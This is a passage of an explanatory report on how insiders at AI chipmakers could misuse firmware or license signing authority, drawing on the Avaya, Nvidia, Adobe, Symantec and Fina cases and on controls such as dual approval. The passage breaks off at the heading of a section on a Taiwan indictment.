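# Insider threats and two-person control of signing keys at AI chipmakers

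## What does signing authority over an AI chip allow?

AI chips are the processors that companies use, often by the thousand, to train and run artificial intelligence models. They depend on firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. The chip's maker attaches a digital signature to each version of the firmware, and the chip will not run a version without a valid signature. Signing authority is the power to produce signatures that chips accept as genuine. A person can have it by holding the secret signing key or by being able to get firmware signed with that key.

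The United States restricts where the most powerful AI chips can be sent, and several researchers have proposed building the enforcement into the chips themselves. Each chip would need an operating license, a signed digital message that lets it run, or run at full speed, for a set time or amount of work. (This differs from an export license, which is a government's legal permission to ship a chip abroad.) Enforcement would then depend on a few signing keys and the people who can use them. An insider, meaning an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access, could in principle lift a restriction on thousands of chips without handling any of them.

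### Keys, signatures and secure boot

A digital signature relies on two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that is kept secret and a public key that anyone can have. To sign a file, a computer reduces it to a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and then combines the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the resulting signature matches the file. If the algorithm is sound, nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key.

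The check shows only that someone with use of the private key signed exactly this file. It cannot show whether the file is harmless or whether the company wanted it signed, so an insider who can use the key could sign a harmful or unauthorized file that would still pass.

Chips apply the check through a procedure called secure boot, which typically runs like this:

1. At the factory, the maker fixes a public key in the chip, or only the key's hash, in memory that nobody can rewrite.
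2. When the chip powers up, a small unchangeable program runs first and reads the firmware and its signature. If the chip holds only a hash, the program also reads the public key and compares it with that hash.
3. The program hashes the firmware and checks the signature against the public key.
4. It compares the firmware's version number with a minimum recorded in the chip. That minimum can only rise, so an owner cannot go back to old firmware that lacks a newer restriction. Engineers call this rollback protection.
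5. If everything passes, the firmware runs. If not, the chip does not start.

This technology is ordinary. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, cites the product brief for Nvidia's H100 data-center chip, which lists firmware authentication, rollback protection and a way to revoke keys. Chip security usually protects an owner against intruders, but O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that under export restrictions the users themselves could be the attackers. An owner who has paid for a corruptly signed firmware image will install it willingly.

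Careful companies keep the private key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs only when its access rules are met. A signing system sends the HSM a hash, and the HSM checks the requester's credentials and returns a signature without ever releasing the key.

### What an operating license would contain

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had valid, current firmware and, where one was required, a current operating license. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the license periodically. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, described the idea in the same year. In O'Gara and colleagues' summary of the scheme, the license sets an allowance,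 a meter counts use, and a throttling mechanism slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The meter could count elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to memory.

In Petrie's 2024 design, each license is a small signed file with three fields: the identity of one chip, an allowance in clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock), and a license number. The sample license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which is just under seven days of work at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for a data-center chip.

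The chip can't compute without a valid license, so the firmware checks for one when the chip starts or its allowance of cycles runs out. The license must match the chip's identity, have a higher number than any license the chip has already used, grant a "reasonable" allowance, and carry a signature that verifies against the regulator's public key. If the license passes, the chip permanently records its number, adds the cycles to its meter and works until the meter reaches zero.

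The sample license expires once its allowance is used up, and any unused allowance is lost when the chip loses power. It has no expiry date, which would require a clock inside the chip that the owner could not set back.

To prevent license reuse, a chip must record used license numbers in memory that its owner cannot alter, and Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of it. The suggested remedy is to issue larger licenses less often. If each license used up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a five-year life would need licenses of about 18 days each. However, a larger license also allows more use of the chip if it is issued corruptly.

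A later proposal, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), moves the check from the firmware to the circuitry. It would spread thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each controlling a function the chip needs to work. A block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever authorizes use. The authorizer returns a license signed for that number alone, and the block checks it with a public key built into its wiring. Old licenses don't work because the block is extremely unlikely to produce the same number twice. A license grants a usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls with each operation. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of an H100.

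### What exists today

As of early December 2026, no maker has publicly said that its AI chips require operating licenses. Nvidia denied it in August 2025, writing in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips have no kill switches and should not have them. Nvidia was describing its own products and arguing against a mandate, but the engineering literature also suggests that AI chips do not require such licenses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms for feasibility and put on-chip metering among those that still need research and development, noting a lack of working prototypes.

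Nvidia has been adding location reporting instead. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia announced its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. The same source describes the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, as another measure to verify where chips are. On November 30, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* that companies outside the United States that rent out AI computing, known as "neoclouds", must use the tool to prove where their chips are.

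The closest thing to an operating license that customers could buy was Intel On Demand, a scheme for Intel's general-purpose Xeon server processors. Its licenses unlocked extra features, such as built-in accelerators for particular tasks. According to the Linux kernel documentation (2022), the customer's system wrote a certificate to the processor and then an activation message, the processor's hardware used the certificate to validate the message, and a full restart switched the feature on. Lenovo's *Enable Intel® On Demand Troubleshooting* lists errors for a key with the wrong processor identity and for a license that the processor already had, so two of Petrie's safeguards have been used commercially. Intel's documentation (2022) also describes a meter that counted the use of each feature.

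Intel appears to have abandoned the scheme. It archived the software repository on November 10, 2025, according to TechSpot, and removed most of the documents from its website. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* interprets the removal as a sign of abandonment. On Demand is a good precedent for the mechanics of chip licensing, but less was at stake because the processor worked without any license. A corruptly issued license would have saved a customer some money, but it would not have given a barred buyer a working chip.

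### One firmware image, or half a million licenses

A firmware signature can affect far more chips than a license signature, because a firmware image need not name a particular chip. Every chip that accepts the maker's key will run the image if the image's version number is high enough, so one improper signature on an image without the license check could free potentially every chip of a model from licensing. Petrie warns that owners could exploit a flawed release indefinitely on chips last updated before it came out, because a chip's minimum version rises only with an update. The same is true of a sabotaged release, and a buyer who paid for one would have a strong reason to refuse updates.

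A signed license is valid for one chip and eventually runs out. A buyer would need roughly 540,000 licenses the size of Petrie's sample to run 10,000 chips for a year. Embedded off-switches would require many more. In one calculation, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and two licenses per block per day, which comes to 20 million signatures a day for the same 10,000 chips. No employee could secretly sign that many by hand, so a server would have to sign them automatically. A corrupt employee would more likely make a single false entry that marks the buyer as entitled to the licenses.

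How much a signer can authorize also depends on how the chip limits a single license. The 2024 design gives only one example of an unreasonable allowance, a negative number. Without a firm upper limit, one license for a billion times the usual cycles would let a chip run until someone switched it off.

The two kinds of authority may also belong to different organizations. The chipmaker signs firmware. Petrie would prefer that a regulator approve licenses, because chipmakers have a conflict of interest, though chipmakers could still distribute the approved licenses. In the 2024 design, the chipmaker's signing authority overrides the regulator's, because the regulator's public key is stored in the firmware and anyone who can get firmware signed can replace the key or delete the check. The 2025 design largely prevents this by putting the public key in the circuitry and having each block treat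 everything outside itself as untrusted.

### Stealing a key and misusing it

Petrie names two ways to obtain illegitimate firmware, which call for different defenses: stealing the maker's private key, or getting an employee to introduce a backdoor or create a modified version.

A thief with a copy of the signing key can sign anything, anywhere, for as long as chips trust the matching public key, and the company's own records won't show it. The remedy is to make the chips stop trusting that public key, which is hard if their owners won't cooperate and impossible if a chip's only public key is hardwired. Petrie therefore suggests separate keys for separate batches of chips, hardware security modules, and a quorum of independent parties who must act together. A threshold signature could enforce the quorum mathematically.

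In key misuse, the key stays in the HSM, and someone gets the HSM to sign something it should not. This gives an insider less power than stealing the key in some respects, because it ends when the company withdraws the person's access, and every signature passes through equipment that can keep a signing log, which records who requested the signature, who approved it and what was signed. But any signatures the insider has already obtained remain valid. An HSM protects a key well against theft but only weakly against misuse, because it checks credentials and cannot detect that a hash belongs to a sabotaged image. Where a company keeps its keys in HSMs, misuse is probably easier than theft for an employee.

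Whoever controls the keys can also switch chips off. Petrie considers an attacker who destroys every key that can make licenses, after which the chips would stop permanently once their allowances ran out. NVIDIA makes the related objection that kill switches are single points of failure. Backup copies of the keys guard against their destruction, but give a thief more places to steal them from.

### Rogue, bribed, coerced, or impersonated

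A rogue insider acts on their own initiative, perhaps from a grievance or in the hope of finding a buyer later. A bribed insider acts because an outsider pays, and a coerced insider acts under threat of violence, exposure or harm to relatives. An outsider can also take over an honest employee's account with a stolen password or through a hijacked computer. That employee has misused nothing and so is not an insider threat, but the HSM receives the same valid credentials as in the other cases.

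Controls differ in which of these threats they can stop. A background check might reveal a history of fraud, but it cannot detect coercion that begins three years after an employee is hired, and it does not help against a hijacked account. Requiring a second person's approval could stop all three, if that person is independent and really examines the request.

No employee is publicly known to have sold signed operating licenses for AI chips, but this is little reassurance because no chip is known to need such a license. The closest experience comes from organizations whose staff already control something comparable: certificate authorities (which vouch for the identity of websites), telephone and software companies that issue unlocking codes, banks, and the custodians of nuclear weapons.

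## At which points could an employee issue an unauthorized license or firmware image?

To issue an operating license for a chip, someone would have to record who owns the chip, decide whether the owner may use it, and have the license signed and delivered. A dishonest employee could misuse any of these steps. The full process does not yet exist, but its outline is fairly clear from Petrie's 2024 design and how Lenovo sold licenses for Intel On Demand.

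### From request to chip

Lenovo's *Using Intel® on Demand* (2024) describes the commercial version. A customer ordered a feature, received an authorization code by email, and entered it on Lenovo's website with the server's serial number and the processor's identity number. The website then generated an activation key for that processor. The instructions describe no human review at this stage, so the emailed code was apparently the only approval required.

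Someone would also have to decide whether the owner may have an operating license. In Petrie's design, the owner sends the chips' identities to a regulator through a web portal or even by email, perhaps with details of the chips' location and purpose. Leaving the decision to a regulator means the chipmaker's staff don't make it, but an outsider could still bribe or coerce the regulator's staff.

Suppose a cloud company has bought 1,000 chips. A clerk enters the company and the chips' identities in a customer record. An analyst checks that the company is eligible, and a licensing officer approves an allowance for each chip. A license server then writes a message for each chip and sends it to the HSM for signing. The signing log records the signatures, and the server delivers the licenses.

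People would probably take part only in the early steps, and the server would renew the licenses from the existing record every few days or weeks. If that record contained a false entry, the server would keep issuing valid licenses from it until someone noticed.

| Step | Who has access | Possible misuse | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer record | Account staff, database administrators | Listing a barred buyer under another name, or adding smuggled chips to an honest customer's record | A second person confirms changes and compares chip identities with shipping records |
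| Eligibility check | Compliance analysts | Accepting an application they know to be false | A second reviewer obtains evidence independently of the applicant; inspectors visit unannounced |
| Approval | Licensing officers | Approving their own request or an excessive allowance | Separation of duties; a maximum allowance that the chip enforces |
| Signing request | Operators of the license server | Requesting a signature without an approval | The signing system verifies the approval itself; administrators close unused accounts |
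| HSM | Key administrators | Loosening the access rules or making an extra copy of the key | Dual control over settings and backups; key administrators cannot request signatures |
| Signing log | Log administrators | Deleting or changing entries | A copy that signing staff cannot alter; regular comparison with approvals |
| Delivery | Support and distribution staff | Requesting a replacement license for a chip that never failed | Proof that the old chip is out of use |

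*What Are Code Signing Best Practices?*, from the certificate authority DigiCert, recommends separating key administrators from signers and promptly removing people's access when they change roles.

A license that names one chip is useless on another, so the risk at delivery comes from replacements, when an entitlement moves to a new chip. Lenovo let customers transfer features from a defective processor to a new one by entering both identity numbers on a website. Customers could also submit reports showing what each processor had installed, but this was optional. If operating licenses worked this way, an employee could record a healthy chip as defective and transfer its entitlement to a smuggled one.

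Petrie suggests unannounced inspections, which are useful here because they do not depend on the company's own records. An employee can falsify a database to show that 1,000 chips are in an approved data center, but an inspector can go there and count them.

### The Avaya licenses

The closest public precedent for an insider making operating licenses is probably a fraud at Avaya, an American business communications company. Avaya sold a telephone system called IP Office, and customers paid extra for licenses that unlocked features such as voicemail. Brad Pearce, a long-time customer service employee, used his system administrator privileges to generate tens of thousands of license keys, which he sold to resellers and other customers. The keys' retail value was over $88 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Individuals Sentenced for Massive $88M Business Telephone System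 Software License Piracy*.

Pearce's wife, Dusti, kept the accounts. Their main customer was Jason Hines, whose New Jersey company had lost its authorization to resell Avaya licenses. Hines bought over 55% of the stolen licenses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer System Administrator and Spouse Plead Guilty in Massive Scheme*. Pearce boasted to Hines that no other supplier could provide same-day licenses at prices near theirs, and Hines suggested they "corner" the market together.

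Pearce also took over the accounts of former Avaya employees and used them to generate more keys. He altered information about the accounts to hide this, which kept Avaya from discovering the fraud for many years.

Avaya did eventually notice. Its general counsel, Vito Carnevale, gave a short account in Channel Futures' *How a Fake Channel Partner 'Reaped Millions' in Stolen Avaya Licenses*: the company detected suspicious activity by an employee, worked with the Justice Department and dismissed him in 2018. The indictment followed in 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Indicted in Software License Piracy Scheme* lists a conspiracy charge and 13 counts of wire fraud against all three, as well as money laundering charges against the Pearces. In 2023 all three pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and they received their sentences in June and July 2024:

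| Defendant | Sentence | Forfeiture | Restitution agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brad Pearce | 4 years in prison | $4 million | $17 million |
| Dusti Pearce | 1 year and 1 day in prison | $4 million | $10 million |
| Jason Hines | 18 months in prison, then 18 months of home confinement | $2 million | Over $5 million |

Avaya had tied every license to a particular telephone system. Each system had a memory card with a unique serial number, and its licenses worked only with that card. According to Avaya's *Adding Licences*, a page from the product manual, each key was a 32-character string based on the feature and the card's serial number. This made it hard for a customer to copy a key to another system, but Pearce could generate keys, so he could make a valid one for any buyer's card. Similarly, an insider who can issue operating licenses for chips could make a valid one for any chip, even if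 each license includes the chip's identity.

The case suggests that several controls were missing or ineffective. One administrator could apparently generate keys without a second person's approval. He could also use former employees' accounts and change the records that might have exposed him. If Avaya compared the keys it generated with the licenses it sold, it still missed tens of thousands of keys it had not been paid for, for years.

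Checks on customers were weak too. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Business Owner Pleads Guilty in Massive International Scheme*, Hines was one of the biggest users of the licensing system in the world. He sometimes bought under the alias Joe Brown, which would have made a search for his name less useful. Even so, a review of the largest users should have raised questions about a company that was no longer allowed to resell the product.

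Avaya was losing sales, and each stolen key lacked a matching payment. If a regulator issued operating licenses for AI chips free of charge, it could not detect fraud from missing payments and would have to compare licenses with approved chips instead. But operating licenses expire, so once the regulator found and removed a false entry, the chips concerned would stop working when their current licenses ran out.

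Avaya has since retired the licensing system that Pearce used. Avaya's *Migration of ADI licenses* shows that the replacement also ties each license to one system's identity, so preventing a similar fraud still depends on controlling who can generate licenses.

### From source code to signed firmware

Firmware is not issued to an individual customer, so there is no customer eligibility to check. The company has to decide whether the image is the one it means to release.

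*Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, divides code signing among a developer, a signer and a verifier. The developer writes, builds and submits the code. The signer manages the key and checks that the developer is entitled to request a signature. The signer may also examine the code, and the system may require approval from two or more trusted people. The verifier checks the signature. On an AI chip, the verifier is the secure boot program.

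| Step | Who has access | Possible misuse | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Firmware engineers | Hiding a change that disables the license check | Independent code review |
| Build | Administrators of the build servers | Replacing the reviewed image with another | A second, separate build for comparison |
| Release approval | Release managers | Approving an internal test version for customers | A second approver; a test that the restriction still works |
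| Signing | Operators of the signing service | Submitting an image that nobody approved | Two approvers who check the image's hash against the approved release |
| Publication | Distribution staff | Leaking a signed image that the company decided not to release | Restricted access to signed images; a higher minimum version in the next update |

If an engineer tampers with the source code and reviewers miss it, everyone after that can follow the rules and still sign a sabotaged image. The later controls instead protect against signing an image other than the one the reviewers saw.

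### The driver that removed Nvidia's mining limit

Nvidia has released software that undid one of its own restrictions. In early 2021 it began selling the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers, with a limit that made it less attractive for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Notebookcheck reported that the limit cut mining speed from a normal 45 to 50 million hashes (the calculations used in mining) per second to about 25 million.

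The RTX 3060's limit on Ethereum mining was supposed to be hard to remove. Nvidia had told journalists that it was "not just a driver thing", and Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* describes a secure handshake between the driver (the program through which a computer operates the card), the card's firmware and the chip.

In March 2021, a new Nvidia driver, version 470.05, removed the RTX 3060's anti-mining limit. Microsoft had distributed the driver to people testing early versions of Windows 10. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reports that the sites HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase broke the news after finding that their cards ran at full speed. Nvidia spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo said, according to TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*, that the driver had accidentally included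 code for internal development.

Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies stayed online. Wccftech reported that the driver let only a single card mine at full speed, which would have made it less useful to large mining operations. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, Nvidia then updated the mining limit for cards shipped from mid-May and made those cards reject the old driver. People who already had an older card and a copy of the driver could apparently keep using them.

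This was an accident, and it involved a driver on the owner's computer rather than firmware on the chip. But nobody had to steal a key or break the handshake, because the driver came from Nvidia. An AI chipmaker would face a similar risk, since its engineers would probably need test firmware without the license check. An employee who deliberately released it could plausibly call it a mistake.

DigiCert recommends using different keys for development builds and releases. If customers' chips trust only the release key, a leaked test image will not run on them. Separate keys do not help if someone leaves test code in a release, so the chipmaker also has to test that the restriction still works in the final image.

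### Misuse without access to the key

Most of these routes leave the private key in its HSM and run through the systems that decide what to sign.

Attackers used such a route against the software company Adobe in 2012. According to the company's explanation, quoted in *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th* (Esler, 2012), they broke into one of Adobe's machines and from there reached a build server, a computer that turns source code into finished programs. The server was authorized to request signatures from Adobe's signing service, so the attackers used it to submit malicious programs through the same procedure as genuine Adobe software, and the service signed them. Adobe confirmed that the private key never left the HSM.

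The attackers were outsiders, but an employee with control of that server could have done the same. The server had no other rights in the signing system, and its account could reach the source code of only one product. Those limits protected the rest of Adobe's code but did not stop the server from getting malicious programs signed. Adobe also found that the server's configuration did not meet company standards and that the company's process for granting access had not detected this.

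Research on chip licensing has focused on key theft. Petrie's 2025 analysis of attacks on the licensing infrastructure covers stolen keys, destroyed keys and broken network connections, but not how anyone decides which chips to authorize. O'Gara and colleagues treat how to issue licenses as mainly a policy question, although they suggest that engineers could design systems in which several parties issue licenses jointly.

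Joint control prevents misuse only if the parties check requests independently. If three organizations must take part in every signature but their servers all consult the same customer database, one false entry would get past all three. Ansari rates multiparty approval as speculative, with no prototype, and lists practical problems such as what to do when one party fails to respond. If the others can proceed without that party, an insider may need to deceive or recruit fewer people than if every party had to approve.

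## What has happened when staff at certificate authorities issued certificates they should not have?

A certificate authority signs certificates, small files that link a website's name to a public key so that browsers can check they have reached the real site. Its staff resemble the people who would issue operating licenses at a chipmaker, because browsers accept any certificate a trusted authority has signed and rely on the authority to check that the applicant is entitled to it.

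Someone with a certificate for google.com and the matching private key could impersonate Google to any user whose connection they could intercept. In two well-documented cases, at the American company Symantec and at Fina, a Croatian financial agency, staff signed certificates for domain names and IP addresses that belonged to other organizations. Both authorities said the certificates were for internal tests, and there is no public evidence of bribery or malice. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how corrupt employees behave, but they show how much an employee with legitimate access could get signed and how long it took anyone to notice.

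### Symantec's test certificates

In September 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Thawte, a Symantec subsidiary, had issued it during an internal test. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Sacks Staff After Issuing Unauthorized Google Certs*, Google spotted it in the Certificate Transparency logs, public lists of certificates that anyone can search. Since January of that year, Google's Chrome browser had required authorities to log certificates of this type, which involve extra identity checks.

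Symantec's *Test Certificates Incident Final Report* (2015) describes how quality assurance staff entered domains that Symantec did not own into a tool that requested certificates automatically. A separate authentication team should have approved test certificates only for Symantec's own domains, but it did not follow that procedure. Symantec said the tool never saved the private keys, in which case nobody could have used the certificates to impersonate a website.

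Symantec reviewed more than 100,000 test certificates, going back to 1995, and reported 23 that staff should not have issued, including 6 for Google, 7 for the browser company Opera and 10 for three other organizations. Sleevi (2015) wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google then found several more using only the public logs and "a few minutes of work". After a second review, Symantec announced in October that it had found another 164, for domains with 76 owners, and 2,548 for domains that nobody had registered. (Sleevi gives the last figure as 2,458, probably by swapping two digits.) Certificates for unregistered domains were less of a risk because there was no real website to impersonate, and the industry's rules had allowed some of them until April 2014.

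Even Symantec's new lists of test certificates were unreliable. Wilson (2015), in *Symantec Test Cert Misissuance Incident*, opened a public discussion for Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. There, Rob Stradling of Comodo, a rival authority, counted 184 certificates on a list that should have had 164. He also found that public websites had used two of them, although Symantec had said that the test certificates never left its laboratories. Symantec replied that those two were real, properly issued certificates, so it had apparently listed them by mistake.

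### A second team that did not check

Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* quotes the causes Symantec eventually gave. Symantec issued most of the certificates because it kept testing with unregistered domains after the rules changed. Some quality assurance staff could also use old tools to get certificates without any review by the authentication team. Authentication staff sometimes left checks incomplete when a colleague made the request, or requested test certificates themselves.

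Symantec had separation of duties, but some testers could bypass the second team, and that team trusted its colleagues. A chipmaker could easily have the same problem, since its engineers would need operating licenses for chips in the laboratory, and a licensing officer might approve a colleague's request without checking where the chip was. A corrupt engineer could exploit that habit without recruiting the officer.

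A stray test license would also be easier to misuse than a stray test certificate. An impostor can use a certificate only with its private key, so Symantec's tool limited the harm by discarding the private keys. An operating license needs no second secret and would work as soon as the chip's owner received it. Signing test licenses with separate test keys would prevent this, as it would for test firmware.

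### New controls and the loss of browser trust

Symantec dismissed three employees, retrained both teams, and changed its test tools to stop staff from using them to request certificates for domains the company did not own. It also promised stricter approvals for the use of privileged test tools. In answers to questions about a later incident, Symantec confirmed that anyone who wanted to use one would need a justification from senior leaders in two departments and approval from the heads of engineering and policy compliance.

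Google required Symantec to support public logging for all new certificates from June 2016. It also asked for an outside audit of Symantec's claims that employees never had access to the private keys and could not have used the tool to get a certificate for a key of their own. The auditors also had to check whether anyone could tamper with Symantec's internal logs. A regulator could reasonably ask a chipmaker similar questions about its test licenses.

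Audits found that Symantec's problems were not limited to one tool. According to Mozilla, Symantec discovered in September 2015 that unauthorized employees could issue certificates, and it did not fix the last such case until June 2016. It had also failed to review system logs and to renew staff background checks every five years. Around March 2016, after the promised reforms, Symantec issued six more improper test certificates.

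In January 2017 investigators found improper certificates from CrossCert, a Korean company that checked applicants for Symantec and could issue certificates itself. The confirmed total reached 127. Symantec's software flagged requests that broke the rules or contained suspicious words such as "test", but some CrossCert employees overrode the flags. Symantec admitted that nobody reviewed the logs of these overrides. Symantec's training after 2015 had left out partner companies because they had no access to the test tool. A chipmaker that let distributors approve licenses would need to watch their staff as closely as its own.

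The browser makers eventually agreed to phase out trust in Symantec's certificates. Mozilla planned for Firefox to reject the older certificates from May 2018 and to remove most of its remaining trust in October 2018. The dates differed between browsers, according to *Symantec Legacy Root Distrust Dates* from DigiCert, which bought the certificate business. The test certificates were only one of more than a dozen problems on Mozilla's list, so the browser makers were punishing Symantec for years of poor control rather than for a single incident.

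### Fina and the address 1.1.1.1

The internet company Cloudflare runs a service called 1.1.1.1 that converts website names into numerical addresses. An impostor could use a false certificate for this service to send people to the wrong websites. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists 12 certificates that the certificate authority Fina issued for the service without permission between February 2024 and August 2025.

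Fina revoked some of the 12 certificates within minutes, but others stayed valid for weeks or months. All 12 were in the public logs, yet the first known public report came on September 1, 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first certificate. Two days later, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), posted to a Mozilla mailing list, described three that were still valid. By the next day, other readers had found more faulty Fina certificates, including some for private network addresses and for names with spaces in them.

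Fina's explanation, which Perincic gave in *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, was that staff entered the address by mistake while testing the live system. (Fina counts 13 certificates because it includes one for 2.2.2.2, an address that belongs to Oracle.) Entering the same wrong address 12 times looks more like a habit than a slip. Fina's written policy had allowed internal test certificates on the live system since 2019 without specifying which addresses staff could use. Perincic blamed this gap on high turnover among the people who wrote the procedures.

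Fina checked a sample of its certificates, but only those it had issued to customers. A participant in the 2015 Symantec discussion said the industry's rules required authorities to check a random 3% every quarter. If Fina had included its test certificates at that rate, it would have had about a 31% chance of picking at least one of the 12. Sampling works better against large-scale fraud. A buyer with 10,000 smuggled chips would need so many operating licenses that almost any sample would include some. The reviewer would also have to look beyond the customer record, because the licenses would match a false entry there.

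Fina stopped issuing internal test certificates the day after Cloudflare contacted it. It then changed its policy to treat every certificate as if it were for a customer, and hired an auditor it had not used before. It completed its list of fixes by February 2026.

### Why Cloudflare missed the certificates

Cloudflare did not notice the certificates, although it operates some of the public logs and sells a service that alerts customers to new certificates in their names. Its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses. They also had too little filtering, and Cloudflare handles so many names that its staff could not keep up with manual reviews. Because so many of the alerts were irrelevant, the company had not switched them on for all its domains.

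Cloudflare's staff also misjudged two outside reports, on September 2 and 3, before the team saw the message on the mailing list. The team then declared an incident within about 70 minutes.

Cloudflare called the discovery lucky. Browsers generally reject certificates that are missing from the public logs, but most programs that use the 1.1.1.1 service do not check for this. Fina had logged these certificates anyway, but an employee who meant to attack the service would have had good reason not to log them.

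Fina said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates. The possible harm was limited because Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not trust Fina by default, although Microsoft did.

### The break-in at DigiNotar

Attackers did use false certificates in 2011, after breaking into the Dutch authority DigiNotar. They issued at least 531, including one for Google's websites, and investigators identified about 300,000 Gmail users in Iran as the main target. DigiNotar detected the intrusion in July but disclosed it only after the Google certificate came to light in late August. Browser makers soon stopped trusting its certificates, and the company went bankrupt in September.

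This did not require a corrupt employee at DigiNotar. A second approver could have helped only by working on a system that the attackers did not control. The break-in also led to the public logs that later exposed the certificates from Symantec and Fina.

### What the industry's rules require

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary organization of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the main rules. Its *Latest Baseline Requirements*, in the version that took effect in June 2026, require several people in trusted roles to generate a certificate authority's private key together under split knowledge. They also require dual control for storing, backing up or recovering the key.

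The rules cover use of the key in much less detail. The sections on trusted roles, separation of duties, background checks and multi-person control of the private key are blank. More general clauses require authorities to verify the "identity and trustworthiness" of staff and to assign trusted roles separately, and the document incorporates network security rules that also cover trusted roles. One authorized person must deliberately order each signature made with the root key, from which an authority's other keys derive their trust, but the main document does not require a second person.

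| Requirement | Effect on the Symantec case | Effect on the Fina case |
|---|---|---|
| Dual control over storing and copying the key | None; staff did not need to copy the key | None, for the same reason |
| Multi-factor login for accounts that can issue certificates | None; staff had legitimate access | None, for the same reason |
| Proof that the applicant controls the name or address | Would have stopped it, but staff skipped the check | Would have stopped it, but staff skipped the check |
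| Automatic check of the certificate's format before signing | Probably none; google.com is a valid name | Probably none for the three certificates that Zhang reported, whose names and addresses were well formed |
| Records of requests, approvals and the people involved | Could help an investigation afterward | Could help an investigation afterward |

The current rules therefore would not reliably have stopped either case. Both authorities were already breaking the most important of them. A more dependable control is a signing system that refuses any request without recorded proof that the applicant controls the name, even when the request comes from the authority's own staff.

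The Forum is also reducing how long a bad certificate can last. Fina's were valid for a year, but the maximum has been 200 days since March 2026 and will fall to 47 days in March 2029. Petrie's sample operating license would expire in just under seven days.

### Where the comparison with chips fails

Google had a strong reason to look for certificates in its own name, because a false one could harm its users. By contrast, an improper operating license would name a smuggled chip, and the only outsider sure to know about the license would be the chip's owner, who wants the chip to work. If an insider hid the chip in an honest customer's record, that customer might notice, but only if the issuer regularly sent out statements listing the chips it had licensed.

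Licenses are also harder for outsiders to see than website certificates. A public website shows its certificate to every visitor, so Stradling could find old ones in records of past web scans. An operating license would pass from a server to a chip in a private data center. The issuer could publish a log of licenses, but customers might object because it could reveal how many AI chips each company runs. In the 2015 discussion that Wilson started, one participant pointed out that criminals could use the public certificate logs to compile a list of Symantec's customers.

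Browser makers could force Symantec to accept public logging and outside audits because they could stop accepting its certificates, and websites could then buy certificates elsewhere. A chip's owner cannot switch to another license issuer if the chip accepts licenses from only one. A government could impose similar conditions on a chipmaker by law, but shutting down the only issuer would also stop honest customers' chips from working.

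## How much could a corrupt signature be worth to a buyer?

The staff at Symantec and Fina apparently gained nothing from the certificates they should not have signed. An employee who could sign for AI chips might find a buyer, because American export controls keep the best chips out of China and some Chinese buyers pay smugglers for them. No chip is known to need an operating license, so a corruptly signed license has no market price. The best guides to its value are the prices of smuggled chips and the sums that insiders have accepted for similar favors.

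### Which chips China cannot buy

The United States began restricting exports of Nvidia's advanced chips to China in 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. In April 2025 it required export licenses for the H20, a weaker chip, and later that year it let some sales resume, according to *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications case by case for chips up to about the level of the H200, an older Nvidia product. The newer, faster B300 was still off limits in August.

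Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China, but the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that the total for 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that Chinese dealers were selling servers with eight B200 chips, the B300's predecessor, for up to $489,000. That was about 50% more than similar products cost in the United States.

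A single case can be very large. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, with diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026). The alleged total since 2024 is $2.5 billion, according to 何 (2026), in *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人*. Supermicro is not a defendant, according to its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

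### The Taiwan indictment

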